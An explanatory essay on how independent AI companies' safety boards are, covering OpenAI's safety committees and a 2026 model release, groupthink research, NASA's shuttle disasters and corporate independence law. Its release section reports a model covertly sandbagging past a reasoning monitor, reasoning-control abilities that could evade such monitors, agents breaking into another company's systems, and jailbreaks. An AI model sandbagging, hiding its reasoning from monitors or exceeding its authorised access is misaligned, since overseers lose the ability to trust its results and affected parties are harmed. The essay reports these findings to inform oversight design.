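# Board Independence and the Echo-Chamber Problem in AI Company Safety Oversight

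## Who decides whether an AI model is safe enough

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, largely decide for themselves whether those models are safe to train, use and release. They usually give part of that decision to a safety body, which is a board, committee, trust or panel that weighs the risks. Critics worry that a safety body drawn from the company's own people will become an echo chamber, a group whose members share information, incentives and assumptions, so that dissent rarely arises or is rarely heard. The usual proposal is to make oversight more independent by putting people from outside the company on the board or letting outside organisations test the models.

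### The committee of May 2024

On May 28, 2024, having just begun training its next frontier model, OpenAI formed a nine-member Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). Four members were directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired the committee, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes, after which it would send recommendations to the full board.

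OpenAI announced the new committee less than two weeks after dissolving its "superalignment" team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had left complaining that safety had given way to "shiny products". In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) expected Altman's seat on the committee to draw scrutiny.

After OpenAI launched a security committee, John Bambenek, who heads a consulting firm, complained that he saw no outside involvement and that the board seemed to come entirely from inside OpenAI. He warned in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* that it would be hard to prevent an "echo chamber effect" and that such a group might miss the risks of more advanced models.

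Six of the committee's original nine members were OpenAI employees, so "mostly" would have been accurate, but "entirely" is not. The other three, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, sat on OpenAI's board but did not work for the company. In June a fourth outsider joined them, the retired general Paul Nakasone. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts and named two: Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official who already advised the company on security, and John Carlin, formerly of the Justice Department. According to TechCrunch, as cited in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, OpenAI had not disclosed how many such experts there would be or how much influence they would have over the committee.

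Bambenek's worry still applies after the correction, and the job titles strengthen it. Four of the five staff members ran the units whose processes the committee was to evaluate, and Altman sat on both the committee and the board it would advise. But these were also the people who knew the most about the models, and a committee without them would still have had to learn from them. OpenAI rebuilt the committee that September under Zico Kolter and described it as independent, as Peters reported for The Verge.

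### Boards, directors and public benefit corporations

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives, together called management, run the company day to day. Directors typically meet only several times a year, so much of what they know about the company comes from management.

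Boards delegate detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. A committee can make decisions only if the board has given it that power; otherwise it can only make recommendations. The safety committee OpenAI formed in May 2024 was unusual because more than half its members were not directors.

An inside director, such as Altman, also works for the company, while an outside director does not. An independent director is an outside director with no tie to the company or its management that could sway their judgment. A large investor, or the head of a firm that sells to the company, can therefore be an outside director without being independent.

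OpenAI's main business and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The board may therefore give up profit for safety, but it is not required to. Directors have wide discretion in balancing these interests, and members of the public generally cannot sue over how they do so.

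### One release, layer by layer

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Of all the company's releases, this was the most likely to bring every check on management into use.

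The staff who test a model are the first to judge it. Management hires them, and nobody further up sees as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which in-house experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to produce one for the official release. It took less than 12 hours to do the same for the operating system. Early evaluations had already caused alarm, and on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

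Every later layer relies on tests like these, and they have a known weakness. A model might "sandbag", or do badly on purpose to look less dangerous. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately failed. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Even a fully independent board would have the same problem if it relied on the same tests.

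The testers' results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets out the group's powers. Management appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The group receives one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, and it may ask for more testing or an independent expert's opinion. It then recommends that the company launch, wait or change the safeguards, but it cannot block any decision. Management may decide without the group, and the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster."

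The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The board appoints the chief executive, who can see anything in the company and stop anything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how management delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. Some of the delay followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, not including Astra, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI halted certain training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

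In that case management was judging its own work, and it also controls the rules for judging it. Under the 2025 rulebook, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified matching safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the rulebook, but management decides on them, as it does on other matters. In August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, the company was preparing a new version of the rulebook, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). There were good reasons to revise rules that dated largely from 2023. But if management can rewrite the rules, they restrain it only as much as it wants, unless someone above it objects.

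The board sits above them and oversees safety through its Safety and Security Committee, whose members it picks from among the directors. The committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the committee can also delay a release until management has resolved the committee's concerns. On paper, this is the first layer that can overrule the chief executive. But it is weakened because the committee gets most of its information from the management it oversees, and because the rulebook does not require the committee's consent before a launch, so a model is released if the committee stays silent.

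Anthropic's default is similar. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the ultimate decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board learns of the decision promptly afterwards. However, if the case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the assessment. The Trust is a body of trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic, and it elects a majority of the company's board. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible because competitors could all use the marginal-risk argument at the same time.

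A trust of this kind, or a controlling foundation, adds another layer. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors and receive the company's risk assessments. The main power at this level is choosing directors, which makes it possible to replace a board that fails to restrain management. But replacing a board is a slow way to check a decision that management may make within days.

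Management chooses outside evaluators, sets their access and can ignore their findings. OpenAI commits to independent capability testing only when it judges that a launch warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". It invited several organisations to test Astra. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra could follow instructions about the content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for the previous model, and could do much harder mathematics without writing any reasoning down. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning. But the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring would be effective overall. OpenAI published these limits along with the findings, and released the model.

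Irregular, a security firm, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, though OpenAI does not rate their severity on the same scale. Those searches could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary outside access does not include. On this evidence, the insiders saw more danger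 than the outsiders did, most likely because they had better access. One way to give outside evaluators better access is to embed their staff in the company and let them use its internal systems.

The last layer of oversight is the government, whose officials are independent of the company but, in the United States, have little power to stop a release in advance. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily submit models for federal review (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The government may get access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, but A&O Shearman notes that developers remain free to release their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal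 testing centre, also examines models before release under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

State law is more binding, but it largely holds companies to their own promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them write it themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they varied. All twelve mentioned some form of internal or outside oversight, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

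So the people with the fullest view of Astra worked for OpenAI, and those with no stake in its release had a narrower view, less time or no power to stop it. Adding an outsider somewhere in this chain is easy, and OpenAI had already done so in May 2024. It is harder to determine at which layer an outsider would catch risks that insiders would miss or knowingly allow, and what access, freedom to speak and power to stop a release that person or organisation would need.

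## How a group of insiders can miss a risk

The case for putting outsiders on a safety body depends on the claim that capable people who work together on the same models, for the same employer, tend to overlook the same dangers.

### Echo chambers, groupthink and capture

If a safety body approves a model that turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the group may have been an echo chamber, whose members had too much in common to raise doubts or listen to them. But other failures can look much the same.

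Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the 1970s, is a narrower idea than the echo chamber. It describes a group whose members want so much to agree that they stop weighing the alternatives. An echo chamber can form even when members are willing to disagree. For example, five people who have all read the same misleading report can argue freely for a week and still approve the model.

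A reviewer has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from a particular answer, for example because they own shares that would rise in value if the model were released. They may see a flaw clearly and approve the model anyway. Capture happens when people whose job is to check others on behalf of the public or shareholders come to side with those they check, after years of relying on them for information, money or future work. Outsiders are as prone to this as anyone. Sometimes reviewers lack the skill to recognise a flaw, whatever evidence they see.

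Real failures often have several of these causes, but each cause needs a different remedy. Making a reviewer sell their company shares removes a conflict of interest but doesn't correct a misleading report. Replacing engineers with retired officials may break up an echo chamber but leave nobody who can understand the test results.

### The argument for outsiders

Critics such as Bambenek, who warned of an echo chamber at OpenAI, seldom spell out why outsiders would help. Their argument needs four premises:

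1. Insiders share evidence, incentives and assumptions.
2. They therefore tend to miss the same things.
3. Outsiders share less of this evidence and fewer of these incentives and assumptions.
4. Outsiders can get the evidence they need and act on it.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If insiders' mistakes are unrelated, a few insiders already provide a strong check. An outsider who knows only what management passes on will repeat the insiders' mistakes. Finding a flaw also makes no difference if the outsider can neither stop the release nor persuade someone who can.

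A simple calculation shows how much the first two premises matter. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400 (0.24%).

Now suppose all five work from the same briefing. In 20% of cases the briefing leaves out the flaw, and none of them can find it. In the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses it 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer still misses the flaw 30% of the time overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the probability that all five miss it is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵, barely more than 20% and about 80 times the earlier figure. Such errors are correlated, meaning that several reviewers miss the same thing for the same reason.

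| Who reviews the model | Chance that nobody notices the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers whose errors are independent | 0.24% |
| Five readers of one briefing | 20% |
| Six readers of one briefing | 20% |
| Five readers of one briefing, plus a reviewer with separate evidence who misses 30% of flaws | 6% |
| Five readers of one briefing, plus a reviewer with separate evidence who misses 50% of flaws | 10% |

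Adding a sixth reader of the briefing barely reduces the risk, even if that reader never overlooks anything in it, whereas even a rather poor reviewer with separate evidence halves it. The calculation doesn't depend on who employs the reviewer. A staff member who tests the model personally could therefore be the valuable sixth reviewer, but an outside director who reads only the board papers could not.

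These results assume that a single objection is enough to stop a release. Under majority voting, the sixth reviewer would be outvoted whenever the briefing had left out the flaw, and the panel would again miss at least 20% of flaws. But giving every reviewer a veto causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, independently of the others, five reviewers will hold up 23% of safe models and six will hold up 26%. A company that won't accept this many delays will require stronger evidence before it acts on an objection, and will then miss more real flaws.

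The percentages are invented. Real reviewers fall somewhere between full independence and total reliance on one report, depending on how much they share. AI companies' safety bodies mostly meet in private, so the best records of insiders missing a danger come from other organizations, above all NASA, the American space agency. After a fatal accident, investigators published NASA's emails and meeting transcripts.

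### Columbia and the managers' briefings

On January 16, 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed how NASA failed to find out how bad the damage was during the sixteen days in between.

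A team of engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical tool called Crater. Its makers had checked it against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam measured roughly 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this because the tool usually overestimated damage, though they had never tried it on anything so large. They and the managers knew that the foam might instead have struck the panels along the front edge of the wing, but the managers' briefings did not cover damage to those panels, and no manager asked about it. No one explained the assumptions behind the analysis to the managers either.

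The managers had one other source, a tile expert who assured them that any damage would be a maintenance issue after landing. They welcomed this opinion and "sought no others". The whole team therefore decided based on one incomplete briefing and one reassuring colleague, much like the five readers in the example.

Photographs of the wing in orbit would have given reviewers independent evidence, which is evidence that management has not chosen or filtered. NASA's staff and contractors asked for such pictures three times. The Defense Department had begun looking for a way to take them when Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, had it stop. Managers had been more concerned with who was asking than with whether the pictures were needed. NASA later concluded that if managers had learned of severe damage within the first week, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but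 conceivable.

An organisation's layers can keep overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" in *System Effects*. Before each launch, NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. It repeatedly approved flights despite the foam problem because every tier relied on the same evidence and conclusions from the project teams below. OpenAI's chain of review is similar in that its upper layers also depend on reports from below.

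### Shared incentives and honest mistakes

NASA had full-time safety staff, but the programmes they checked provided most of their funding. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters but gave it no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same arrangement thirteen years later. It also found that one manager held several safety posts at once and was responsible for independently assessing their own work.

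During Columbia's flight, these safety representatives were "present but passive" at the meetings. One safety contractor asked whether the damage analysis was adequate, was told it was, and did not pursue the question. When asked about the photographs, the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the shuttle's managers. The safety staff also lacked the means to run detailed analyses themselves, so even one willing to object would have had less information than the people they were challenging.

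Vaughan (2004) concluded that the launch of Challenger was a mistake and not misconduct, after working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages and the transcripts of 160 interviews. She had expected to find that money and deadlines drove people to accept risks they could see. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, after a contractor's engineers had objected to the launch, and the presidential commission's report listed several occasions on which managers seemed to have broken NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan recalls studying the three most controversial of these apparent violations and finding, in the thirteenth month of the project, that the managers had followed the rules.

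Her explanation is the "normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as the process by which departures from safety norms become ingrained in an organisation. Shuttles had returned safely with damaged O-rings so often that the damage came to seem normal, and the same happened with foam strikes. Deadlines still mattered, but mainly because they affected which problems NASA investigated thoroughly. NASA would ground the fleet over a cracked fuel duct, an obvious threat, but it would not delay flights for months over an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

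Some of Vaughan's evidence is testimony from people who had good reason to present themselves as honest. The strongest part of her case, the comparison with NASA's written rules, does not depend on their honesty. If she is right, removing financial interests from a safety body is only a partial remedy. A reviewer with no stake in the launches who sat through the same meetings and watched the same safe landings could have come to share the insiders' belief. An AI company that has released one model after another without a catastrophe is building a similar record.

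### Hiring people who already agree

NASA's managers learned their shared belief on the job, but a shared belief can also come from who joins a company and who leaves. People who think nobody should build frontier models seldom apply to AI companies, and people who lose faith in how their company handles the risks tend to leave, as Leike left OpenAI. Some employees do join because the technology frightens them, but they have usually also concluded that building the models carefully is better than not building them, so a panel of them would start out agreeing on that question.

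An experiment with 135 groups of three students gives some idea of how unanimity affects a group's decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked each group to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. In most groups, each member saw only part of the file, and that part made the best candidate look worse than the rest, although the three members together had all the facts. The researchers asked everyone privately for a first choice and then used the answers to decide whom to group together, which is in effect what a company does when it hires people for their beliefs.

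All 19 groups whose members had the full file chose the best pilot. When the three members had partial files and favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the best pilot. The figure was 26% when the members disagreed but were all wrong, and 62% when one of them favoured the best candidate. Groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, while the others talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. In one group that began in agreement, the members named their candidate, found that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts.

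Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody was right, apparently by making people talk longer and bring up more information. A single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split, which is encouraging for anyone proposing to add one outsider to a board. But in 38% of the groups that included someone who favoured the best candidate, that person failed to persuade the other two. The researchers could not choose who would identify the best candidate from partial information, so some of the benefit may have come from those members' ability rather than their dissent. The participants were also students choosing an imaginary pilot for a chance at a CD voucher, and their careers did not depend on the answer. Engineers who have spent a year on a model would probably be harder to persuade.

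### Facts and doubts that stay unspoken

The pilot experiment belongs to a line of research that began with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). In that study, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose the best one. In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of the best candidate's weak points but only two of the eight strong points, though the four members together had all eight. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might know things they did not.

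Discussion did not correct the students' mistake. In one version of the experiment, 61% privately preferred the candidate that the partial files favoured before they talked, and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus suggested that a fact known to all four members is more likely to come up than a fact known to only one, because any of the four can mention it, and that people tend to bring up facts that support the choice they have already made. They had expected groups with divided opinions to do better, but only 12% of those groups chose the best candidate, against 24% of groups whose members leaned the same way, a difference that could be due to chance. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues later found that disagreement did help, and they think the earlier experiment failed to create the disagreement it was supposed to test.

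The main result has held up. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they discussed the scattered facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

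This supports the second premise of the argument about outsiders, since even insiders who know different things will talk mostly about what they have in common. But it also weakens the argument, because the sixth reviewer in the arithmetic is useful for knowing a fact that the other five lack, and discussion tends to lose such facts. Familiarity may help to bring them out. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve and divided the clues among the members. Groups of people who knew one another did better than groups of strangers because they pooled what they knew. Groups of two acquaintances and one stranger also did well. Strangers did better only when everyone already had all the clues. A safety board made up entirely of newcomers could therefore be worse at sharing information than the insiders it replaced.

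Unlike these students, Columbia's engineers had reason to be afraid. They told investigators that anyone who raised a contrary view about safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers. Managers also expected them to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove danger without the photographs that the managers had refused. An AI company puts its staff in the same position if it delays a release only once they have shown that the model is dangerous.

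Doubts went unheard even near the top. At a meeting on January 21, Ham expressed hope that NASA had good reasons for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses. About three hours later, Ham called the reasoning "lousy" in an email to the head of the shuttle programme, but the managers' level of concern did not rise. Robert Daugherty, an engineer elsewhere in NASA, simulated landings with two flat tyres, which damage near the wheels could have caused. Daugherty sent the worst results to his own managers and a few chosen engineers, and the reassuring ones to a wider group.

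Much of this resembles what Janis called groupthink. His eight symptoms include self-censorship, overconfidence and a low opinion of outsiders. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* reports that social scientists found similar signs in the Challenger launch. The engineers who objected to that launch worked for an outside firm, and NASA had never lost a crew in flight. But this is weak evidence that groupthink causes bad decisions. Janis worked largely from histories of policy disasters, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Someone who starts from a disaster can usually find signs of conformity in the meetings before it, but doesn't learn how many similar meetings led to good decisions. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues add that later studies of groupthink have mostly asked people to rate their discussions afterwards, when their own theories about what makes a group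 succeed can bias their answers. The experiments on scattered information are better evidence of how groups go wrong, and the failures they found don't depend on pressure to conform.

The Columbia record also limits the first premise, because many NASA insiders were worried about the foam. The group with the power to act did share one view, however, and the people who could have corrected it worked for the same agency.

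### Appointing someone to disagree

If agreement is the problem, a company could assign one of its own people to argue the other side. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether this works. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case while reading arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the researchers had written in advance. In some versions, one of these supposed participants argued for a much larger award. The arguments were word for word the same, but participants learned either that they were the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

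In an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and appointed devil's advocates, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then found that a sincere dissenter improved the number and quality of people's solutions more than an appointed one did. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their views.

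An appointed critic is still better than none. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal friction. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the decisive facts are harder to uncover. A safety body would gain more from a member who really doubts that the model is safe. Such people are hard to find in a company that hires people who believe in its work, and this is a better reason to look for members outside the company than any suspicion that the staff are dishonest.

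Insiders can organise themselves to do better, however. The investigators contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders ask for minority opinions and bad news. When nobody offers a minority opinion, they treat the silence as a warning, and management has to do the critical examination itself. The programme also gives authority over technical requirements to people who are not responsible for cost and schedule. So the second premise describes a tendency that good organisation can resist. The Navy had decades to learn how its reactors fail, though, and did not face a competitor about to launch a better one.

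### What outsiders saw at NASA

NASA also had outside reviewers, and their record is mixed. Congress created an independent safety panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Vaughan notes that the panel inspected too rarely, and that problems seldom reached safety staff unless NASA's own engineers had already called them serious. In 1996 the panel examined a plan to hand most of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and found no unacceptable risks. In 1999 another review team judged the shuttle programme's culture "too insular" and its safety organisation not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed a safety office that could stop any flight by holding one of three "keys" to every launch, but no such office was in place when Columbia launched in January 2003.

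The outside reviewers with the best results did far more than attend meetings. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre with about 3,200 staff and its own laboratories, follows Air Force rockets from design to orbit and formally certifies by letter that each is ready to launch. The investigators reported that 2.9% of the launches it checked had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The rockets and customers also differed, so Aerospace's review can't explain the whole gap.

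## What makes a safety board independent

Calling a reviewer independent means little without specifying of whom. The Aerospace Corporation, for example, was independent of the firms that built the rockets, but it worked for the Air Force, which needed them in orbit. An AI company's safety body could be independent of at least five different parties.

A safety board needs to be independent of several groups. The most obvious is management, which makes most release decisions and wants them upheld. Investors are another. A partner in an investment fund may be quite willing to overrule a chief executive, but seldom when that would reduce the fund's returns. Large customers and suppliers want new models on time. The state may want a model kept from the public but also want early access for its own agencies. The last group is the research field, a small community whose members train one another,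 read the same papers and move between the same employers, so a researcher who has never been paid by OpenAI may still share its staff's beliefs about which dangers are real.

A board member who is independent of one group may depend on another. A large investor's representative has good reason to oppose excessive pay for the chief executive, but less reason to oppose a rushed launch that would make them both richer. Someone who owns part of a rival company may be fully independent of management, but has a financial incentive to find the company's models unsafe.

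### Seven tests

Formal rules on independence mostly concern board members' jobs, pay, shares and relatives. The case for outsiders also depends on whether they see things differently from insiders, get evidence and act on it. Seven questions cover both the formal rules and these further requirements.

| Dimension | Test |
|---|---|
| Employment | Has the member recently worked for the company, or do they hope to work there next? |
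| Money | Would the member, or an institution they care about, lose much if the company delayed a model by a year? |
| Social ties | Would voting against management cost the member a friendship or the respect of people they see often? |
| Appointment and removal | Can the people whose work the member judges decide who gets the seat and who keeps it? |
| Evidence | Can the member get test results and question staff without management choosing what they see? |
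| Authority | If the member and their colleagues object, does the release have to wait? |
| Outlook | Can the member name in advance one result that would make them vote against a release and another that would make them vote for it? |

Evidence and authority depend mainly on how the board seat is set up, so a company can't supply them by choosing a better person. They also matter in a different way from the other conditions for independence, because a member with a financial interest in a launch may still speak up about a flaw, but can't if they never hear about it.

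The outlook test rules out people at both extremes. Someone who would approve any model adds nothing to a panel of insiders, and management will soon learn to ignore someone who would reject every model.

### What stock exchanges measure

Companies that list their shares on the New York Stock Exchange must have a majority of independent directors. Under the NYSE's Listed Company Manual, the board must decide that a director has no "material relationship" with the company, and the director must also meet specific limits, most of which cover the previous three years. A director is not independent if, in that time, they worked for the company, an immediate relative was one of its executive officers, or either of them received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, excluding directors' fees and certain pensions. A director is also not independent if they currently work for another firm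 and payments between that firm and the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years.

Nasdaq's Listing Rule 5605 uses the same three-year period and $120,000 threshold. Its limit on business payments is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, and it applies to directors who are partners, controlling shareholders or executive officers of the other organisation.

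Under NYSE rules, owning shares, even a large number, does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent, because the exchange says its concern is independence from management. That makes sense for a board that protects shareholders' money, since a director with a large holding has good reason to watch how management spends it. On a safety committee, the same holding gives a member a financial reason to favor launching a product. An AI company could therefore fill its safety committee with large investors and truthfully call them all independent under the exchange's rules.

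The NYSE exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. An AI company controlled by a foundation might qualify for this exemption if it listed its shares there.

The rules are stricter for the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. The resulting regulation, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, bars committee members from accepting any consulting or advisory fee from the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to exempt small sums, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. Members also may not be "affiliated" with the company, which means controlling it, being controlled by it or being under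 the same control as it. Someone who owns no more than 10% of the voting shares and isn't an executive officer is presumed unaffiliated.

The more useful half of the regulation sets out the committee's powers. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. It can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The committee must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report doubts about the accounts. So for financial reporting, American law already covers evidence and much of authority. These rules don't apply to the safety of a company's models, but a company could adopt nearly identical ones for that purpose.

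### What Delaware judges add

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. When shareholders sue on a company's behalf, Delaware judges have often considered more than the numerical limits in deciding whether its directors can be trusted to handle the claim.

In January 2001, four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares at $30 or more. The chief executive, Larry Ellison, sold $894 million worth. On March 1 the company announced that it had missed its forecasts, and the price fell below $17. Shareholders alleged insider trading. Oracle formed a committee to decide whether to pursue the claims. Its two members, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, had joined the board after the sales. The committee had its own law firm, whose independence nobody disputed, and full power to decide without the rest of the board. Its lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses,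 and its 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle should drop the case.

Courts rarely rule against such a committee (Dallum, 2009), but this court did. Both members were professors at Stanford, and so was one of the defendants, Michael Boskin, who had taught committee member Grundfest. Another defendant, Donald Lucas, had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to parts of the university where Grundfest worked, and a conference centre there bore Lucas's name. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford, and Ellison had been discussing a $170 million scholarship programme.

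The committee replied that none of this could hurt its members, because they had tenure, they did not raise funds, and no defendant could take away their jobs. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, Judge Leo Strine (2003) agreed that nobody dominated or controlled them but still ruled against the committee. If control were the test, he pointed out, a wealthy man could investigate his equally wealthy brother. Strine wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus." He reasoned that directors belong to institutions in which some things are "just not done", and that a court should not assume they are unusually brave.

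The committee had the burden of proving its independence, and Strine's concern was that the professors' connection to their colleagues would be on their minds as they judged them. He did not find that they had been lenient, and someone in Grundfest's position might even be harsher, to avoid seeming to play favourites. In 2004 the same court ruled for the remaining defendants, so the committee may well have been right. But it was set up to settle the matter for others, and its ties kept it from doing that. A safety body with the same kind of ties would have the same problem, however careful its reports.

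Strine based the ruling on a general sense of human nature and observed that neither side had cited any social science on how people behave in such a position. He also thought it easier to refuse a friend's request than to accuse the friend of wrongdoing. Voting to delay a model is a refusal, so ties like those at Stanford may do less damage in such a vote. They would matter more if a safety body had to judge whether executives had hidden a test result or broken the company's own safety rules.

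In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court considered both a director's loyalties and a board's ignorance. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. Whether the suit could go ahead depended on one of them, W.J. Rankin, the company's former chief financial officer. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) recounts that Rankin had spent 28 years at Blue Bell and owed his career to the Kruse family, which founded the company. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after Rankin.

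There was good evidence that Rankin was independent. He had once supported removing the chief executive, a member of the Kruse family, as chairman, which the chief executive opposed. A lower court thought this showed enough independence. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the alleged facts suggested "very warm and thick personal ties". A director can oppose the chief executive on how to organise the board and still be unable to decide impartially whether to sue them. By the same reasoning, a safety director's willingness to question the marketing budget does not show that they would stop a launch.

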